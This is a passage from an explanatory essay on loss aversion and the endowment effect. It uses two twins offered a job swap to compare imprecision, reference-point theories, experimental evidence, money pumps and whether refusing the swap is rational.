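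A newer alternative explanation is caution. People are often unsure how much a good is worth to them, so they may buy only at a low price and sell only at a high one. Suppose each twin thinks 12 days off are worth between $8,000 and $12,000. A cautious Albert would give up at most $8,000 to get them, and a cautious Ben would want at least $12,000 to give them up. Both would refuse to swap at $10,000, even though neither gives extra weight to losses. Caution also fits the job question, where respondents tended to choose the new job that was closer to their old one.

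Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, tried to measure the two causes separately. They asked 92 students to price lottery tickets and let them answer "I am not sure" at any price. They used the range of unsure answers to measure imprecision and attributed the rest of the gap to loss aversion. Imprecision accounted for the whole gap for some students and none of it for others. Unlike Chapman and colleagues, they found that people with larger gaps were more loss averse. But the researchers calculated loss aversion from the same prices as the gap itself, which made some correlation almost inevitable. The students also received no payment for their choices.

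None of this refutes the 1991 theory, which concerns riskless choice and does not require people to treat gambles the same way. But if loss aversion in swaps is unrelated to loss aversion anywhere else, the main evidence for it is the refusal it is supposed to explain. A test on real workers could separate loss aversion from caution. Albert, for example, could ask Ben what the extra days are like, and a clear answer would make him less uncertain. If he had refused out of caution, he should then accept a smaller bonus to switch, but if loss aversion was the only reason, he would still want about the same bonus.

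## What sets the twins' reference point, and is refusing the swap irrational?

Kahneman's prediction holds only if Albert treats $50,000 as his normal salary by the time the offer arrives. The 1991 theory describes what happens once a reference point moves, but Tversky and Kahneman deliberately left open what moves it. Munro and Sugden point out that Tversky and Kahneman switch freely between what people own and what they are used to when describing their evidence. Later economists proposed that people compare an outcome with what they expected.

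### Owning, being used to, and expecting

Munro and Sugden use the example of a man who buys a newspaper every morning to show how what a person owns can differ from what he is used to. As he walks up to the stand, he owns money but no newspaper. If his reference point is what he owns, the paper is a gain and its price is a loss. But if his reference point is what he is used to, he already counts on having the paper, so going without it would be a loss.

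They suggest using ownership as the reference point for a short bout of trading, such as buying and selling shares, and habit for recurring spending. A job is more like the newspaper, because Albert has arranged his life around next year's salary but doesn't own it as a student owns a mug. However, a theory in which habit sets the reference point has the same mathematical form as older models of acquired tastes, such as a smoker's need for nicotine or a listener's growing enjoyment of music, so it is hard to distinguish from the changes in taste considered earlier.

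Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006) gives the best-known theory of expectations as reference points. In this theory, people's satisfaction depends on both what they have and how that compares with what they expected. Their expectations must also be realistic, so they can't expect to do something they won't want to do when the time comes.

Suppose having the extra money is worth 10 points, and so is having the extra days off. Gaining either one unexpectedly adds another 10 points, and losing either one unexpectedly takes away 20. If Albert expects to keep position A, keeping it is worth 10 points. Swapping is worth nothing, because having and gaining the days adds 20 points and losing the money takes away 20, so he stays. But if he has known since the coin toss that he would move to B after a year, moving is worth 10 points, because he feels no loss in giving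 up money he didn't expect to keep. If the firm cancelled the move, staying would be worth nothing, because losing the days off he was counting on would cancel the 20 points from having and gaining the money.

The three accounts therefore disagree about when a twin refuses:

| What sets the reference point | Offer just after the coin toss | Surprise offer a year later | Swap planned from the start |
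|---|---|---|---|
| What he owns | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| What he is used to | Has no preference | Refuses | Refuses |
| What he expected | Has no preference | Refuses | Swaps |

Just after the toss, a twin is still used to his old job, and until a moment ago he thought either new position equally likely. So neither habit nor expectation has yet made one of them his reference point. In Kahneman's version, the offer comes after both men have settled in, and by then all three accounts agree.

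The mug experiments left no time for habits to form, but they don't separate the effect of ownership from that of expectation, because a student who has just received a mug probably also expects to take it home.

### An experiment on expectations

To separate the two, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, changed what people expected without changing what they held. Each of 1,024 participants in Bonn found one of two objects in a cubicle, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and rated how much they liked and wanted each. The researchers treated an unusually strong preference for the object at hand as a sign of loss aversion. Participants then received one of two new objects, such as a USB stick or a set of erasable pens, and could ask to swap it for the other. This was an ordinary offer in some sessions, but in others participants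 knew there was a 50% chance of a swap whatever they chose.

If ownership or habit sets the reference point, the forced swaps should make no difference, because a participant's choice matters only when no swap is forced. If expectations set it, forced swaps should make loss-averse people keener to trade. Someone who tries to keep the USB stick expects an even chance of ending up with either object, so either outcome brings some sense of loss. Asking for the swap removes the uncertainty. In the version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model that the researchers used, a person with a λ of 1.5 should try to keep the stick only if they value it at least 1.67 times as much as the pens. A person with a λ of 0.5, for whom gains weigh more than losses, should try to keep it even if they value it only 0.6 times as much.

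With the ordinary offer, 38% of participants swapped, and the threat of a forced swap didn't change that figure on average. But the effect of the threat depended on λ. On the fitted line, it reduced swapping by about 12 percentage points at a λ of 1 and increased it by about 10 points at a λ of 2. An account based only on ownership or habit can't explain this pattern. Expectations don't explain it perfectly either, since the model predicts no change at a λ of 1, and the observed effect was zero nearer 1.5.

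The results for the ordinary offer also conflicted with the version of the model that the researchers used, in which people choose the plan that will be best for them once they expect it. That version predicts no reluctance in a plain swap, so Albert would plan to switch for a bonus of $100. In Bonn, fewer than half of the participants swapped, and the more loss-averse ones were less likely to swap. A looser version, in which people may remain stuck with any plan they would carry out once they expected it, allows for this. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that current possessions may also influence the reference point directly.

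In a companion experiment, 500 students at the University of California, San Diego, said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, and others depended on a coin toss but had the same average, because loss-averse people should do less work when the rate is uncertain. In a later task, students had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get a flat payment of either $20 or nothing. They offered about 26% more work when the flat payment would probably be $20 than when it would probably be nothing. The flat payment didn't depend on how much they did, so this suggests that they were working toward the amount they expected to earn.

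### Twins who would rather swap

Not everyone in the same study appeared to be loss averse. The researchers classified 24% of participants in Bonn and 29% in San Diego as gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than equal losses. The average λ was about 1.5 in Bonn and 1.65 in San Diego.

These shares are less certain than they look. In San Diego, the estimates were only precise enough to identify 11% of students as gain-seeking and 39% as loss averse, and the other half could have been either. A participant in Bonn who preferred the object they didn't have might have liked it more. The researchers answer that a taste for thermoses could not have predicted how people later reacted to offers involving pens. That is a good reason to believe some of the variation is real, but it doesn't show that each person has been classified correctly. A person's λ also seems to depend on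 the task. Among the San Diego students, the λ from transcription work had a correlation of only 0.09 with the λ from lotteries.

With a λ of 0.5, the twins would want to swap. Once Albert is used to position A, switching gains him 10 points of leisure and loses him only 5 points of income, so he asks to switch, and so does Ben. Because the twins have identical tastes, either both want to switch or neither does. If the laboratory shares carried over to jobs, Kahneman would be right about roughly three pairs of twins in four.

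### What refusing costs

By the preferences they had in their old job, the twins lose nothing by refusing the plain swap, since they found the two positions equally good. They can lose by refusing when the firm improves the offer. On the earlier figures, with a λ of 2 and only changes counted, Albert wants an extra $5,000 a year to move, so he turns down position B with an extra $4,000. From the old job, he would have chosen that package by 14 points to 10. Ben wants an extra $10,000, so he turns down position A with an extra $9,000, which he would have preferred from the old job by 19 points to 10.

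The twins probably wouldn't have predicted their reluctance to swap. In two experiments, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) found in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* that people without an object underestimated how much they would value it once they had it. Before the coin toss, Albert and Ben might therefore think that the result hardly matters because they can always switch later. They might give up part of the raise or a few days off to keep the option to switch, and then never use it.

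In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) describe a more general error, in which people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. This magnifies the endowment effect. After a year in position A, Albert may imagine living on $40,000 while still feeling like a man who is used to $50,000, and overlook that he would get used to the lower salary, as he did to the higher one. Munro and Sugden see a similar short-sightedness in the student who won't trade a mug for chocolate but would prefer the chocolate almost immediately after trading. If this kind of error keeps Albert in his job, part of his refusal comes from a bad forecast of his own tastes.

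### Could someone exploit the twins?

Economists often test whether preferences are consistent by asking whether they permit a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that leaves them worse off than at the start. Loss aversion usually protects the twins from a money pump by making them refuse trades, although people whose preferences change with every trade seem vulnerable to one.

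With linear values and a λ above 1 for every good, a pump is impossible. A person accepts a trade only if its gains, in points, are at least λ times its losses, so the gains exceed the losses. The total value of what the person has, counting each unit at its worth as a gain and leaving λ out, therefore rises with every accepted trade. So no series of accepted trades can bring the person back to where they started or leave them with less of everything.

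Gain-seeking twins have no such protection. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the firm lowers Albert's salary by $1,000 each time he switches. Moving from A to B gains him 10 points of leisure and counts as a loss of 5.5 points of income, so he accepts. Once he is used to $39,000 and 22 days off, the firm offers him $48,000 and 10 days. That gains him 9 points of income and counts as a loss of 5 points of leisure, so he accepts again. He is then back in his original position, earning $2,000 less than when he started.

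Loss-averse people can also be vulnerable if their values show diminishing sensitivity. Suppose someone holds six goods and values a gain of w units of any of them at √w and a loss of w units at −2√w. A dealer offers one unit of each of five goods in return for six units of the remaining one. The person accepts, because the five small gains add 5 points and the large loss subtracts only 2√6, or about 4.90. The dealer waits for them to get used to their new holdings, then makes the same offer for the next good. After six such trades, the person has given up six units of every good and received five, leaving them with one unit less of each. They would have refused the whole series as a single deal, because losing one unit of each good scores −12.

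The same can happen with only income and leisure. Munro and Sugden give a numerical example that translates into three jobs, A, B and a middle one that pays $45,000 with 16 days off. The worker strongly minds losing the first six days off but hardly minds losing six more, so losing six days takes away 13 points and losing 12 takes away only 14.

| Move | Change in leisure | Change in income | Total |
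|---|---|---|---|
| A to the middle job | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| Middle job to B | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| B to A | −14 | +17 | +3 |

This worker's moves bring him back to where he started, and the firm could charge a small fee for each one. He is loss averse throughout, since every loss outweighs an equal gain. But he isn't one of Kahneman's twins, because in the old job he would have preferred the raise to the vacation, by 17 points to 13. The twins would never move directly from B to A on these terms, since they would lose more than they gained.

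Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in circles because of diminishing sensitivity, and they proposed a condition to rule it out. If a person would willingly get from x to y through a series of exchanges, judging each one from what they hold at that moment, then they must not strictly prefer x once they hold y. Since people always prefer more of everything, the condition also rules out a series of exchanges that leaves them with less of everything. Munro and Sugden think the condition is psychologically plausible, because people's reluctance to leave their current position makes every step of a cycle harder.

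The condition allows the twins to refuse the swap. The additive formula satisfies the condition if each further loss hurts more than the one before, which means giving up diminishing sensitivity for losses. According to Starmer and Sugden, Kahneman told Sugden shortly before Tversky's death that an early version of the paper had disturbed Tversky by showing that the 1991 theory allowed cycles, and that Tversky liked how the new axioms excluded them. Starmer and Sugden suspect that the cycles bothered Kahneman less.

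### Is refusing a mistake?

Kahneman thought consistency was a good ideal but didn't expect people to achieve it. In an interview with the philosopher Catherine Herfeld, he said that the consistency requirements of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, looked sensible and that it was better to satisfy them, but that they were "completely impossible psychologically". He was talking about gambles, but the same attitude would make the twins' refusal an understandable departure from a good standard. Tversky was harsher about economists who changed the standard to fit what people do, and called them "lawyers for the misguided".

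Starmer and Sugden don't think such economists were making excuses. In their view, many behavioral models describe considerations that might influence a reasonable person, without settling what rationality requires in the abstract. They make this point about behavioral models in general, but it applies to Albert. He might reasonably care that a pay cut would force him to change how he lives, even though the textbook map shows only where he would end up.

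Kahneman and Tversky counted a difference in choices as a framing effect only if people would, on reflection, consider the two problems effectively identical. Someone who approves a health policy when it is described in lives saved but rejects it when it is described in deaths can see that the policy hasn't changed. Albert may not think that choosing a raise in his old job and keeping it a year later are the same problem. If he has since signed a more expensive lease, the problems differ. If he has changed nothing except what he regards as normal, the case for calling his refusal inconsistent is stronger.

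At the end of their 1991 paper, Tversky and Kahneman declined to judge in general whether loss aversion is rational. They said it depends on whether the reference point affects how people experience the outcome as well as how they choose. Kahneman and Tversky had already distinguished experienced value from the value that guides decisions in their 1984 article. A bias toward the current position is justified if the disadvantages of leaving will hurt more than the advantages please. It is doubtful when the consequences last a long time and people soon adapt to them.

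A job lasts long enough for adaptation to matter. Suppose again that the extra income and days are worth 10 points each to have, on top of the points for gaining or losing them, and that Albert takes a year to adapt. The firm offers him position B with an extra $3,000 a year. In the first year, what he has would be worth 3 points more, but the pain of the pay cut would outweigh the pleasure of the extra days by 4 points, leaving him 1 point worse off. Once he had adapted, he would be 3 points better off every year. Albert is therefore right to refuse if he expects to leave the firm within a year, but if he plans to stay for five, he would give up a total of 11 points by refusing.
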